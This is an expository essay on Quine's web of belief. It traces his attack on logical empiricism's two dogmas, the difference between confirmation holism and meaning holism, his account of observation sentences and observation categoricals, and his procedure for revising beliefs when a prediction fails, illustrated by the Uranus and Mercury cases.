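# Quine's web of belief and holism about meaning

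## The empiricist theory of meaning that Quine attacked

Someone who believes that the bacterium behind tuberculosis is rod-shaped will expect to see small rods when looking at an infected patient's sputum through a microscope. But that expectation also depends on many other beliefs, including that the microscope enlarges things without changing their shape, that the sample came from someone who really has the disease, and that preparing the slide did not ruin it. If no rods appear, any of these beliefs, including the first, may be false. The example comes from Carl Hempel (1905–1997), a German-born philosopher of science, who used it in a 1950 essay that A. J. Ayer later included in his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959).

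W. V. Quine (1908–2000), a logician and philosopher who spent his career at Harvard, thought that a person's beliefs, or those of a whole science, form one connected system. Only the outer edge of the system has direct contact with experience, at the points where people compare predictions with what they observe. Philosophers call this picture the web of belief. It began as a claim about evidence, but many philosophers have since drawn from it a far more contentious claim about language, that a word means what it does because of its connections with other words and beliefs in the web. If this is true, it is hard to see how two people with different beliefs could ever mean the same thing, what connects words to the things they stand for, or how a child could learn one word before learning the rest.

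Quine developed his web of belief by attacking the views of the logical empiricists (also known as logical positivists), a movement of the 1920s and after with its centre in Vienna, and above all those of Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who influenced him most. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) accuses them of two dogmas, both based on a theory of what meaning is. The first is that truths divide into two fundamentally different kinds, those that rest on meaning and those that rest on fact. The second is that every meaningful statement is equivalent to some construction out of terms for immediate experience.

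### Meaning as a method of testing

The positivists used a criterion of meaning to tell genuine questions from questions that only look genuine. Hempel stated it at the start of his essay, originally titled *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*. A sentence has cognitive meaning, and so can be true or false, only if its meaning alone makes it true or self-contradictory, or if experience could at least in principle test it. By this standard, much of traditional metaphysics has no cognitive meaning, and neither do speculations in biology about "vital forces" that no conceivable evidence could detect.

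That criterion determines only whether a sentence has a meaning. According to the verification theory of meaning, a statement's meaning is the method of confirming or disconfirming it. Quine traced this idea back to the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce. On this theory, two statements mean the same if exactly the same experiences would count for and against each.

The theory is appealing. Suppose somebody says that the soup is too salty, then insists that tasting it, asking the other diners and measuring the salt would all be irrelevant. It is not obvious that this person has claimed anything.

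The idea proved hard to make precise. Ayer proposed that a sentence has empirical content if, together with suitable extra premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone. This fits the tuberculosis hypothesis well, but, as Ayer himself saw, it gives every sentence empirical content. For example, "The absolute is perfect", a stock example of metaphysical nonsense, passes the test if we add the premise "If the absolute is perfect, then this apple is red." Together they imply "This apple is red", which the added premise does not imply by itself. Ayer tightened the rule, but Hempel and the logician Alonzo Church each found a way around the tighter version. In remarks he added for the anthology, Hempel concluded that empirical significance belongs to systems of sentences roughly the size of a scientific theory, rather than to single sentences, and that philosophers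 would do better with notions that admit of degrees, such as a system's simplicity and predictive power.

### Truths that owe nothing to experience

Logic and mathematics had long been a problem for empiricists. If all knowledge of the world comes from experience, it is hard to explain how we know that 7 + 5 = 12, which we don't test by experiment. The positivists replied that such truths are not about the world. Carnap illustrated this in "The Old and the New Logic" (1930–31, included in *Logical Positivism*). "It is raining or it is snowing" is informative because it rules out the possibility that it is doing neither. "It is raining or it is not raining" rules out nothing, so it has no content and is true by its form. Carnap held that all of mathematics is of this kind, even the theorems that are hard to see.

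Philosophers call a statement *analytic* if it is true by virtue of meaning alone. "Bachelors are unmarried" is the standard example. *Synthetic* truths, such as "There are brick houses on Elm Street", hold because of how the world is. In the verification theory, analytic truths are the limiting case, because every possible experience confirms them.

Carnap relied more heavily on the analytic/synthetic distinction. From the 1930s he held that scientists can choose among many languages, which differ in more than notation, and that no single one is correct. Within a language, scientists decide what to believe from the evidence. Their choice of language needs no such justification, though some languages may be more convenient than others. This view depends on the distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, because Carnap had to be able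 to tell whether any given change in a theory was a change of belief or a change of language.

### The circle around "analytic"

Quine complained that nobody had explained the word "analytic". He accepted logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stay true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". But "No bachelor is married" becomes a logical truth when one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so explaining why it is analytic requires explaining synonymy. Dictionaries don't explain it, because lexicographers only report synonymies that already exist in people's usage. One could define synonyms as expressions that can be swapped anywhere without turning a truth into a falsehood, but in a language with no words for necessity, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well pass that test without being synonyms. Adding the word "necessarily"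 rules out this pair, since it is not *necessary* that creatures with hearts have kidneys. But "necessarily", in the sense required, just means "it is analytic that", so the argument has what Quine described as the form of "a closed curve in space".

Carnap could write out rules for an artificial language and call every sentence that is true by those rules analytic. Quine answered that this shows which sentences get the label but doesn't explain what the label means. In his view, certain statements count as "semantical rules" only because they appear on a page under that heading.

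A group of notions that can be explained only in terms of each other is not necessarily defective. Quine's demand for an explanation from outside the group rests on a standard that he did not spell out in 1951, namely that the explanation should be fit for natural science and so should not take meaning for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Hempel* also stresses that Quine granted logical truths and explicit abbreviations from the start, and those may be all that a builder of formal languages needs. Other critics, including H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, thought his doubts led to the absurd conclusion that people could not understand their own words. That objection fails because Quine doubted that meanings exist as objects, and one can doubt that without doubting that people talk sense.

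Quine later softened his position, suggesting that a sentence is analytic for a speaker who learned that it was true by learning to use one or more of its words. "Bachelors are unmarried" presumably qualifies. But he never conceded that such sentences have a special kind of warrant. "Force equals mass times acceleration" is a better example here than the sentence about bachelors. Even if it is true by definition, physicists might drop it for the same sort of reasons that lead them to drop any other piece of theory. This is the stronger part of Quine's attack, and it does not depend on the charge that explanations of analyticity are circular.

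### Carnap's attempt to build the world out of experience

The verification theory seemed to offer a way out of the circle. If two statements are synonymous when the same experiences confirm them, then we can define an analytic statement as one that is synonymous with a logical truth. This definition depends on the assumption that each statement has its own confirming experiences. The strongest form of this assumption is *reductionism*, the view that one can translate any meaningful statement into a statement about immediate experience.

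Locke and Hume held a similar view about single ideas, which they thought either come straight from the senses or are compounds of others that do. By the twentieth century, empiricists took the unit of meaning to be the whole statement rather than the word. Their task was then to specify a language containing only logic and terms for experience, and to translate everything else into it. Carnap attempted this in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), translated into English as *The Logical Structure of the World*. He planned to start with concepts of one's own experience, define physical concepts from those, then define concepts of other people's minds from the physical ones, and end with the concepts of the social sciences. Quine regarded Carnap as the first empiricist to take serious steps toward doing the reduction instead of merely announcing it, and admired how many sensory concepts he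 defined from very little.

Carnap's reduction breaks down at the step from experience to physical things. He represented each point of space at an instant by four real numbers, *x*, *y*, *z* and *t*, and proposed to spread colours and other sensory qualities over these points. The basic statements about the physical world would then have the form "Quality *q* is at *x*; *y*; *z*; *t*". He gave general rules for deciding which of these statements are true: spread the qualities so as to get the "laziest world" (Quine's phrase) that fits one's experience, and redistribute them as more experience comes in.

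When nobody is looking at a red brick, Carnap's rules still assign red to its location, because they favor a world in which the brick stays red over one in which it flickers. If somebody later discovers a trick of the lighting, the best overall distribution of qualities may change, and the statement that red was there may go from true to false, although nobody has had any new experience of the brick at the earlier moment.

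Carnap's rules guide us on when to assert that a quality is at a point, but they do not supply a sentence about sensations that means the same. The phrase "is at" remains, because the rules, in Quine's words, "counsel us in its use but not in its elimination". He was explicit that this was a failure of principle, in addition to the sketchiness of Carnap's account. Further work of the same sort would not have helped, because whether red is at one point depends on the whole distribution of qualities over points.

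Carnap gave up on translation in his later writings. Leitgeb (2009) still defends the programme, arguing in *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?* that an adapted system can satisfy many, though not all, of its original demands. The demand that matters for Quine's argument is statement-by-statement translation.

Quine's more important target was a milder form of reductionism that had survived. One may admit that translating statements into the language of experience is hopeless and still suppose that each synthetic statement has its own range of experiences that would make it more likely, and another range that would make it less likely. This supposition connects the two dogmas. If experience bears on each statement separately, there could be statements that no experience would count against, and those would be the analytic ones. Defining "analytic" as this limiting case therefore depends on the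 assumption that experience bears on statements separately.

### The fabric and the field of force

Quine thought that Carnap's rules, though not a translation, were a good simplified sketch of what scientists really do. His own view is in effect that sketch without the hope of translation. In the last section of "Two Dogmas" Quine describes all our beliefs, from casual geography to atomic physics and pure logic, as "a man-made fabric which impinges on experience only along the edges". He then compares science as a whole to a field of force whose boundary conditions are experience. Boundary conditions constrain what happens inside a field, but in Quine's field they do so only loosely. A conflict with experience at the edge calls for some readjustment inside, but there is always more than one way to make it.

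(Neither image is a web, strictly speaking. Quine does speak of a "network" in the paper, and he and J. S. Ullian later called a textbook *The Web of Belief*.)

By a statement "near the edge" of the fabric of our beliefs, Quine meant one that people would tend to revise first in response to particular experiences. Some possible experiences would lead people to give up only the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street, along with a few others on the same topic. Other experiences would do the same for the statement that there are no centaurs. The laws of logic and the most general laws of physics are part of the same fabric, but they lie far inside because no particular experience has much to do with any one of them. Quine held that people can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, if need be by pleading hallucination, and that no statement is immune to revision.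 He pointed out that people had already proposed giving up the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) to simplify quantum mechanics.

Carnap agreed with Quine that experience tests sentences in groups and that scientists may revise any sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Quine, they disagreed most deeply about how revisions are justified. Carnap held that revising an analytic sentence amounts to choosing another language, and that convenience may guide that choice in a way it doesn't guide belief. Quine replied that simplicity and convenience play a part in every revision, so all revisions have the same kind of justification.

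Carnap had wanted to define physical objects in terms of experience. Quine instead treated them as posits, which people assume because doing so makes experience easier to predict. He compared them with irrational numbers. Even someone who cared only about fractions would do well to pretend that numbers like √2 exist, because the algebra becomes much simpler and one law about fractions can be derived from another in far fewer steps. Similarly, assuming that bricks and electrons exist helps people infer one statement about experience from another, though nobody can define these objects in terms of experience.

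Earlier writers had anticipated much of this. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906) that a failed experiment in physics shows that at least one of a group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. Hempel concluded from the tuberculosis example that the cognitive meaning of a statement depends on its logical relations to all the other statements in the language.

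### Holism about evidence and holism about meaning

Duhem was writing about evidence and Hempel about meaning. *Confirmation holism* is the view that evidence bears on groups of sentences, and on hardly any sentence by itself. *Meaning holism* is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Meaning Holism* (2014) adopts a strong form of this view, in which a change in the meaning of any one word changes the meaning of every other.

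Meaning holism has two rivals, atomism and molecularism. Atomists think the meaning of a word such as "squirrel" depends on no other word, and perhaps only on a causal link between squirrels and uses of the word. Molecularists think it depends on a few other words, such as "animal", much as the meaning of "kill" plausibly depends on "cause" and "die". Holists see no point at which this dependence ends, since "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", "koala" to "Australia", and so on through the language. Molecularists need a principled distinction between the few links that make up a word's meaning and the many that only reflect what people believe about squirrels. This closely resembles the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, so Quine's attack threatens molecularism most, though in recent decades philosophers have grown more hopeful about drawing a workable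 version of the distinction.

People often confuse confirmation holism with meaning holism, and Quine's wording encourages this. Philosophers commonly trace meaning holism to his remark that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science", but that remark concerns what experience can confirm or disconfirm. A conclusion about the meanings of words requires a further premise that ties meaning to confirmation. The obvious candidate is the verification theory of meaning, which Quine took over from the people he was criticising. Without such a premise, one can accept confirmation holism and reject meaning holism. A physicist could accept everything Duhem wrote about experiments and still hold, with the atomists, that "squirrel" means what it does because of squirrels, regardless of what anyone believes about Australia.

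## How observation checks a theory

In "Two Dogmas" Quine wrote that our beliefs touch experience only along the edges, but he did not explain what experience is or how a belief could touch it. He gave his mature answer in *Pursuit of Truth* (Quine, 1992), first published in 1990, and again in *From Stimulus to Science* (Quine, 1995). Both books describe a series of steps from the firing of nerve endings to general predictions such as "When it snows, it's cold", which Quine called the checkpoints of science.

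Quine thought that scientists work mainly to understand the world or to change it, rather than to predict things. But whatever they want a theory for, they test it by its predictions. He compared prediction to the runs and outs that decide a game of baseball.

### From nerve endings to sentences

Scientists usually say that their evidence is observation, a notion that Quine found awkward to analyse. An object such as a rabbit influences what people believe only through the light, sound and so on that reach the body, so Quine started at the body's surface rather than with observable objects, as some philosophers had. A person's *stimulation* on some occasion is the set of all the sensory receptors that fire then, in the order they fire. Quine presented this as a physical counterpart of the total momentary experiences that Carnap had started from in the *Aufbau*. Unlike those experiences, receptors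 are part of the physical world that science already describes.

A theory consists of sentences, and logic connects sentences only with other sentences. Stimulation can therefore confirm or contradict a theory only through sentences that people accept or reject directly in response to it. Quine called these *observation sentences*, and his examples include "It's raining", "It's getting cold" and "That's a rabbit". Speakers must be able to assent or dissent without further investigation, whatever they were doing at the time. Everyone who knows the language and witnesses the occasion must also give the same verdict. "My knee hurts" does not qualify, because the other people present can't tell. Neither does "That man is a bachelor", because a stranger can't tell by looking whether he is married.

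Observation sentences are *occasion sentences*, which are true on some occasions and false on others. "Men are mortal" is a *standing sentence*, because its truth doesn't vary from one occasion to the next.

The *stimulus meaning* of an observation sentence, for a given speaker, consists of the range of stimulations that would prompt assent and the range that would prompt dissent. Because a stimulation includes every receptor that fires, the stimulations in one range can differ greatly. One sighting of a rabbit comes with a cold wind and another with the smell of coffee. They belong to the same range only because the speaker responds to them in the same way.

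No two people share receptors, so a stimulus meaning belongs to one speaker, and it is a fair question why speakers ever agree. Quine answered that natural selection has given human beings similar standards of similarity. He spelled out what this involves in another paper of 1995, since translated into Portuguese as *Naturalismo ou viver com os próprios recursos* (Quine, 2020). If one witness finds the first of three scenes less like the second than like the third, another witness probably will too, even if their feelings differ. This explains the agreement, but the definition of an observation sentence requires only that people do agree, which is also what allows children to learn such sentences from adults before they know any others. (Donald Davidson, a philosopher who owed a great deal to Quine, preferred to locate the evidence in the outer objects to which both people respond.)

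The boundaries of observation sentences are vague. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time may not know whether to say "That's a swan", and Quine did not settle how long someone can think before a verdict no longer counts as outright. He openly treated the boundaries as sharp to make the logic easier to follow.

### Whenever this, that

A theory of the weather can't imply "It's raining", because that sentence is true only while it rains, and the theory's truth doesn't change with the weather. Adding a place and a time gives a standing sentence, whose truth value is fixed, such as "It is raining in Boston at noon on 4 March 1990". The theory could imply that sentence, given enough facts about that morning. In the 1970s Quine tried joining such sentences in pairs, which he called observation conditionals. But Velloso (2006), in *Os categóricos de observação*, points out that a standing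 sentence is itself a hypothesis, which no witness can verify on the spot. Someone standing in the rain can't tell by looking that it is 4 March or that this is Boston.

Quine's later solution was to join two observation sentences, unchanged, in a generalisation of the form "Whenever this, that", such as "When the sun comes up, the birds sing". He called a sentence of this kind an *observation categorical*. Its two parts are true on some occasions and false on others, but the whole is a standing sentence, so a theory can imply it. We can test the example by listening at sunrise, without needing to know the date.

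One sunrise without birdsong shows that the observation categorical "When the sun rises, the birds sing" is false, but no number of sunrises with birdsong shows that it is true, since the birds might be silent tomorrow. Quine therefore agreed with Karl Popper, who saw science as a process of conjecture and refutation, that pure observation can count against a theory but never in favour of it. He qualified this by noting that scientists do argue in support of hypotheses, but by reasoning from other beliefs, some of them theoretical, often with the help of statistics.

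In some categoricals, the two observations must be about the same thing. "When a willow grows at the water's edge, it leans over the water" is false if a willow at the water's edge stands upright, even if another willow leans over the water. Quine called these *focal*, and the ones about sunrise and birdsong *free*.

### The pink mineral

In Quine's main example, which is imaginary, a team of mineralogists in the field finds an unfamiliar crystal with a distinctive pinkish cast and calls it litholite. One of them makes a conjecture about its chemical composition. From the chemistry he already accepts, he works out that if the conjecture is right, any piece of litholite will give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. This prediction is an observation categorical, at least for people with his training, because he and his colleagues can recognise litholite by sight, read a thermometer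 and recognise hydrogen sulfide by its smell. They test the prediction by heating a sample and smelling for the gas.

This categorical has to be focal. On the free reading, a rotten egg in the laboratory bin would be enough to make the prediction come true, because hydrogen sulfide gives rotten eggs their smell.

If the mineralogists smell nothing, the categorical is false, and so is at least one of the sentences from which they derived it. The false sentence need not be the conjecture, because the derivation also relied on a good deal of accepted chemistry, common-sense platitudes that nobody would bother to state, and perhaps some arithmetic. Which belief to give up is a separate question. If they do smell the gas, they can provisionally add the conjecture to the chemistry they accept.

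Scientists also work in the opposite direction, from observation to hypothesis. Suppose somebody notices willows leaning over a stream and guesses that each root of a willow mainly nourishes its own side of the tree. Together with the beliefs that roots get more nourishment from wetter ground and that nourishment makes branches grow, this guess implies that willows at the water's edge lean over the water. It also implies other observation categoricals, which are more interesting to test because its author made it up to fit the leaning willows.

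### Whether observation already contains theory

Many philosophers of science have objected that observation is *theory-laden*. What scientists report observing depends on the theories they hold, so their reports look like a poor check on those theories. These philosophers point to reports such as "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping", which nobody would make without knowing some chemistry.

Quine agreed that scientists in practice seek evidence only until people who know the subject can agree. "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" is therefore an observation sentence for chemists but not for everybody else. Under a stricter standard, which applies to a whole speech community, a sentence qualifies only if any witness who knows the language and has all five senses would accept it on the spot. If chemists perversely kept demanding more evidence, they would mostly end up with sentences of this kind. Quine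 allowed a few exceptions, such as the indescribable smell of some uncommon gas.

Quine's main reply is that we can take an observation sentence either as a whole or word by word. Taken as a whole, it is a string of sounds that a speaker associates with a range of stimulation, and its words matter no more than syllables do. In this sense it contains no theory, even for chemists. Taken word by word, it shares vocabulary with theoretical sentences, as "That's water" does with "Water is H₂O", and in this sense even the simplest observation sentences are theory-laden.

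Science needs observation sentences to be connected as wholes with sensory stimulation and also to share words with theory. If people did not connect the whole sentence with stimulation, they couldn't settle it by looking. If it shared no words with the theory, the theory could not imply any observation categorical (a generalization of the form "Whenever this, that") that contains it. Earlier empiricists such as Hans Reichenbach had kept the observational and theoretical vocabularies apart, and then needed special "bridge principles" to connect them. Quine didn't need these because, in his account, the two vocabularies overlap.

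Quine's reply still leaves observation fallible. Suppose the heated litholite gives off a different gas that smells exactly like hydrogen sulfide. All the chemists present will assent to "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" and be wrong. They can retreat to "There's a smell of rotten eggs", which anyone who can smell can judge, but then they need "Hydrogen sulfide is what smells like that" as an extra premise when they derive their prediction. That bit of theory was hidden in the original observation sentence, and the chemists can question it now that it is a separate premise.

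Callaway (1991), in *W.V. Quine and the Pursuit of Truth*, raises the harder case of two astronomers, one a follower of Ptolemy and the other of Copernicus, who both assent to "The sun is rising" at dawn. The Copernican denies that the sun is literally going up, so the sentence arguably means something different to each of them, and Quine's discussion doesn't cover any meaning beyond stimulus meaning. This matters little for testing theories. If both astronomers' theories imply a categorical about what happens when the sun rises, they will agree on whether a given morning refutes it. But the case makes it doubtful that people who share a sentence's stimulus meaning share everything one might call its meaning.

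### How much a theory predicts

Quine used stimulus meaning to define a theory's *empirical content*. He called an observation categorical *analytic* for a speaker if every stimulation that prompts assent to its first part also prompts assent to its second. "Robins are birds" is analytic in this sense for most speakers, because whatever makes them say "robin" also makes them willing to say "bird". All other observation categoricals are *synthetic*. He had attacked these terms in 1951, but here he applies them only to observation categoricals, one speaker at a time, and explains them by dispositions to assent. A sentence, or a set of sentences, is *testable* if it implies at least one synthetic observation categorical.

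The empirical content of a testable set consists of all the synthetic observation categoricals it implies. Quine also included categoricals synonymous with these, so that a difference in wording alone would not count as a difference in content. Two categoricals are synonymous if their corresponding parts have the same stimulus meanings. Two theories are empirically equivalent for a speaker if they have the same empirical content for that speaker, and for a community if they are equivalent for every member.

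Most sentences of a theory have no empirical content on their own. A toy theory with invented chemistry shows how a set of sentences can have empirical content even though none of its members does.

1. Litholite contains loosely bound sulfur.
2. Anything that contains loosely bound sulfur gives off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C.
3. Anything that gives off hydrogen sulfide smells of rotten eggs.

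By the stricter standard of observation, people can tell by their senses whether something is litholite, whether a thermometer shows it is hotter than 180°C and whether it smells of rotten eggs, but not whether it contains loosely bound sulfur or gives off hydrogen sulfide. The three sentences together imply "Whenever litholite is heated above 180°C, it smells of rotten eggs". This is a synthetic observation categorical, so the theory is testable.

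If any one of these sentences is removed, the other two are compatible with every possible pattern of observations, because we can always fill in the unobservable facts so that both are true. Without sentence 1, litholite may contain no sulfur, and then it may smell of anything or nothing. Without sentence 2, the sulfur may stay where it is. In that case, for example, we can suppose that everything contains loosely bound sulfur and that nothing gives off hydrogen sulfide. Without sentence 3, the gas may have no smell. So no single sentence or pair of sentences implies a synthetic observation categorical, and the three have empirical content only together.

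Quine said that a set of sentences large enough to imply an observation categorical has "critical semantic mass". The phrase recalls nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium below a certain size cannot sustain a chain reaction.

The rule that single sentences lack content has exceptions. A synthetic observation categorical has content because it implies itself. Verhaegh also notes in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that joining the members of a testable set with "and" always makes one long testable sentence. The rule is therefore a claim about the sentences that scientists actually use, and Verhaegh argues that Quine regarded it as an empirical fact about scientific language, supported by the history of science. Quine granted in a reply to the philosopher Robert Nozick that a language made up only of observation sentences would be an exception, but he saw no hope of building a science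 as powerful as ours in such a language.

In 1951 Quine held that the set of sentences needed to imply something observable was the whole of science. By 1991 he considered that "needlessly strong" and spoke of clusters of sentences just large enough to do so. Verhaegh sees this as a change of emphasis, though many readers have taken it as a retreat. The toy theory gives some reason to agree with Verhaegh, since it reaches critical mass with three sentences only because it leaves so much out. A full derivation would also have to include the reliability of the thermometer, the state of the observers' sense of smell and whatever mathematics the chemistry depends on. Scientists don't write such lists, and Quine thought that sorting out all the premises would be a Herculean labour. According to Legg's review *Willard Van Orman Quine, From Stimulus to Science*, he nevertheless suggested trying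 it for some substantial piece of science such as Newtonian mechanics, in the hope of finding unexpected logical connections and a new hypothesis to test.

### Content that comes too cheaply

Sentence 2 of the toy theory implies no prediction by itself, but the theory needs it to imply one. One might then say that a sentence has empirical content derivatively if removing it from some testable set of sentences would make that set untestable.

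Unfortunately, this gives empirical content to almost every sentence. Take any sentence *P* and any synthetic observation categorical *C*. Together, *P* and "If *P*, then *C*" imply *C*. *P* does not usually imply *C* alone, and "If *P*, then *C*" does so only in the unusual case where the falsehood of *P* would also guarantee *C*. Both sentences are therefore usually indispensable. For example, if *P* is "The absolute is perfect" and *C* is "When the sun comes up, the birds sing", the sentence about the absolute gains empirical content through the same construction that defeated Ayer's criterion.

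Quine recognised the problem in 1995. He wanted to give credit only to sentences that belong to an *interesting* set with critical mass, but he admitted he had no rigorous standard for what makes a set interesting.

In his paper of the same year on naturalism, Quine called a sentence testable in a "liberal or holistic" sense if, together with sentences people already accept, it implies an observation categorical that those sentences do not imply alone. The conditional "If the absolute is perfect, then the birds sing when the sun comes up" therefore cannot be used to make the perfection of the absolute testable as long as nobody accepts it. But this makes testability depend on what people happen to believe, and a metaphysician who accepted the conditional would make the perfection of the absolute testable.

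This problem does less damage to Quine than to Ayer, because Ayer needed his criterion to separate sense from nonsense and Quine never used testability for that. Quine thought many respectable sentences are untestable even in the liberal sense, including many in history and social science and some in the hard sciences. People accept these sentences because they fit well with their other beliefs or make the whole system simpler, and the sentences sometimes lead to a testable hypothesis. The definition of content for a *set* of sentences also still works, because the absurd pair does imply a prediction, and silent birds at sunrise would show that at least one of the two sentences is false.

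Quine has no principled way to say which individual sentences have anything to do with experience. This is a problem because he also held that whether a sentence is scientific depends on what it contributes to a theory with testable predictions, and a metaphysician could say that "The absolute is perfect" contributes to such a theory.

### Laws with unstated exceptions

All of this assumes that theories strictly imply their predictions. Quine doubted that they often do. His example was "Sodium chloride dissolves in water". Everyone accepts this law about table salt, but it has exceptions. If you keep stirring salt into a glass of water, eventually no more will dissolve. One can add "unless the water is already saturated", but other exceptions remain (the grains might be coated in wax), and nobody has a complete list. The law holds *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal), and it is vague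 what the other things are.

The law is therefore false as a strict generalisation. As chemists understand it, it does not strictly imply that the salt in front of them will dissolve, so a derivation that relies on it does not strictly imply an observation categorical. According to Quine, scientists treat the law as true until a prediction fails, and anyone who then wants to blame the law has to explain, with a plausible subsidiary theory, why this case was an exception. He thought that much of science is cushioned in this way, and he mentioned a suggestion that the broadest laws are never refuted by observation but just go out of fashion.

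Quine accepted this consequence. His definition of empirical content applies only to sentences and sets of sentences that "flatly" imply synthetic observation categoricals, and he conceded that his scheme could not capture how a science that has lost this connection with observation still responds to experience. This is a large concession, because most working theories rely somewhere on a law like the one about salt and so have no empirical content under a literal reading of his definition.

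Statistical premises cause the same trouble. Suppose the mineralogists believe only that substances with loosely bound sulfur *nearly always* give off hydrogen sulfide when heated. Litholite might be an exception, so nothing strictly follows about it. The smell is at best probable, and a piece of litholite that gives off no smell is evidence against the conjecture but doesn't refute it. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the exceptions are, and Quine left such questions to the mathematics of probability and statistics.

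## What gets revised when a prediction fails

Suppose the mineralogists heat their litholite and smell nothing. Call their conjecture *H*, their failed prediction *O*, and the other beliefs they used to derive *O* (their auxiliary assumptions) *A*. It follows logically only that *H* and *A* are not both true. Ten logically independent premises can be marked true or false in 1,024 ways, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all ten are true.

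According to Duhem, a physicist who claims to have refuted a hypothesis "accepts implicitly the accuracy of all the other propositions he has used", so the refutation is only as good as his confidence in those propositions. Duhem still thought that physicists could not reasonably blame whatever they liked, because some opinions are unreasonable even though they contradict nothing. He credited physicists with a "good sense" that lets them recognise such opinions, but he did not reduce it to rules.

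The philosopher Elliott Sober has objected that scientists usually know which belief to blame when a prediction fails. For example, when a woman takes a pregnancy test, neither result gives her a reason to change her mind about how reliable such tests are, because finding that out takes a very different experiment. Verhaegh replies that Quine denied only that *logic* singles out the false belief, and that Quine made several attempts to describe the other good reasons people can have for blaming one belief rather than another.

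### Quine's procedure

In *Pursuit of Truth* Quine set out five steps that someone should take after an observation categorical (a prediction of the form "Whenever this, that") turns out false. He admitted that real scientists proceed less logically than his account describes.

1. Find a set of accepted sentences that together imply the false categorical.
2. Exempt any sentence that the implication does not need.
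3. Of the sentences that remain, give up the one that seems most suspect, or the one that matters least to the theory as a whole.
4. Check whether the rest of the set still implies the false categorical. If it does, restore the sentence and try giving up a different one. If that doesn't work either, give up both, and continue like this until the implication is gone.
5. Look through the rest of the theory for other sets of sentences that imply whatever you have just given up. Break those implications in the same way, until the theory seems consistent again.

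Step 4 matters because a theory can imply the same false prediction by more than one route. Step 5 is how a failed prediction leads to revisions further inside the web. Suppose the mineralogist had adopted his conjecture because a laboratory found loosely bound sulfur in a sample that a colleague had sent in. If he gives up the conjecture, he has to change other beliefs too. He might conclude that the laboratory made a mistake, that the colleague sent the wrong mineral, or that litholite varies from place to place. If he blames the laboratory, he will have to reconsider its other results.

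*The Web of Belief* (1978), a textbook by Quine and Ullian, illustrates the same kind of reasoning with a murder. The detectives believe that Abbott, Babbitt or Cabot did it. Abbott's name is in the register of a respectable hotel in Albany, and Babbitt's brother-in-law says that Babbitt was with him in Brooklyn. Suspicion falls on Cabot until somebody notices him in television footage of a ski meet. The detectives now believe that one of the three is guilty and that each of them is innocent, and these four beliefs can't all be true. The hotel register and the footage are good evidence, but the brother-in-law's word and the assumption that nobody else stood to gain from the death are weaker.

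Quine and Ullian think the detectives should suspend judgment about both weak points until they learn more. Taken literally, Quine's five steps would have them give up only one, since that removes the contradiction. But if they gave up only their belief in Babbitt's innocence, their remaining beliefs would commit them to his guilt. So it can be more reasonable to give up more than consistency requires.

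### What makes one revision better than another

Quine's main advice for step 3 is a "maxim of minimum mutilation", which is to disturb existing beliefs as little as possible. This competes with simplicity, because scientists will accept a great deal of disturbance to make the whole theory much simpler. The ultimate aim is to predict future observations correctly, and Quine said there is no recipe for that. In 1995 he added that nobody knows how to measure conservatism or simplicity in general, let alone weigh one against the other.

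*The Web of Belief* lists five virtues that make a hypothesis worth adopting. The first is conservatism, or minimum mutilation, which means that the hypothesis should conflict with as few existing beliefs as possible. The second is modesty. If a caller apologises for dialling a wrong number, it is more modest to suppose that his finger slipped than that he is a burglar checking whether anyone is home, because slips are more common.

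Simplicity, the third virtue, is easiest to see in graphs, where people draw the smoothest curve that passes near the measured points. The simplicity of science as a whole counts most. Newton replaced the plain idea that heavy things fall with the more complicated idea that every body attracts every other, but the result was a single theory of falling stones and orbiting planets. Quine and Ullian asked why hypotheses that people find simple should tend to be true. Part of their answer is that people judge simple hypotheses more leniently. If a measurement falls slightly off a smooth curve, people put it down to error, but if it falls equally far off a curve full of kinks, they say the curve should have had another kink there. Quine and Ullian also suggested that natural selection favoured people whose sense of simplicity helped them to predict.

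The fourth virtue is generality, which conflicts with modesty because a hypothesis that covers more cases also assumes more. The last is refutability, which requires that some imaginable event would count against the hypothesis. But we can keep almost any hypothesis if we change enough other beliefs, so Quine and Ullian treated refutability as a matter of degree. The more we cherish the beliefs we would have to give up to save a hypothesis, the more refutable it is. When a medium summons a spirit and hears nothing, her followers can keep believing in her powers by saying that someone in the room is interfering, without giving up any belief they cherish.

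### Uranus and Mercury

In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated by as much as two minutes of arc (a thirtieth of a degree). Their calculations relied on Newton's law of gravity, on many years of observations, and on the assumption that they knew about every body large enough to affect Uranus. They could have revised the law or supposed that it didn't apply to Uranus, but they gave up the assumption about the known bodies instead. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

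Quine and Ullian used this case to explain what is wrong with *ad hoc* hypotheses, which cover only the observations they were invented to explain. A special exemption for Uranus would have accounted for the strange orbit but predicted nothing else, whereas astronomers could use the hypothesis of a new planet to work out where to look for it.

Mercury seemed to pose the same problem. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward a little on each circuit. The pull of the other planets explains all but 43 arcseconds of this movement per century, or about one degree every 8,400 years. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Observers searched for decades without finding it. In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds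 without extra matter, and physicists gave up Newton's law as an exact law of gravity.

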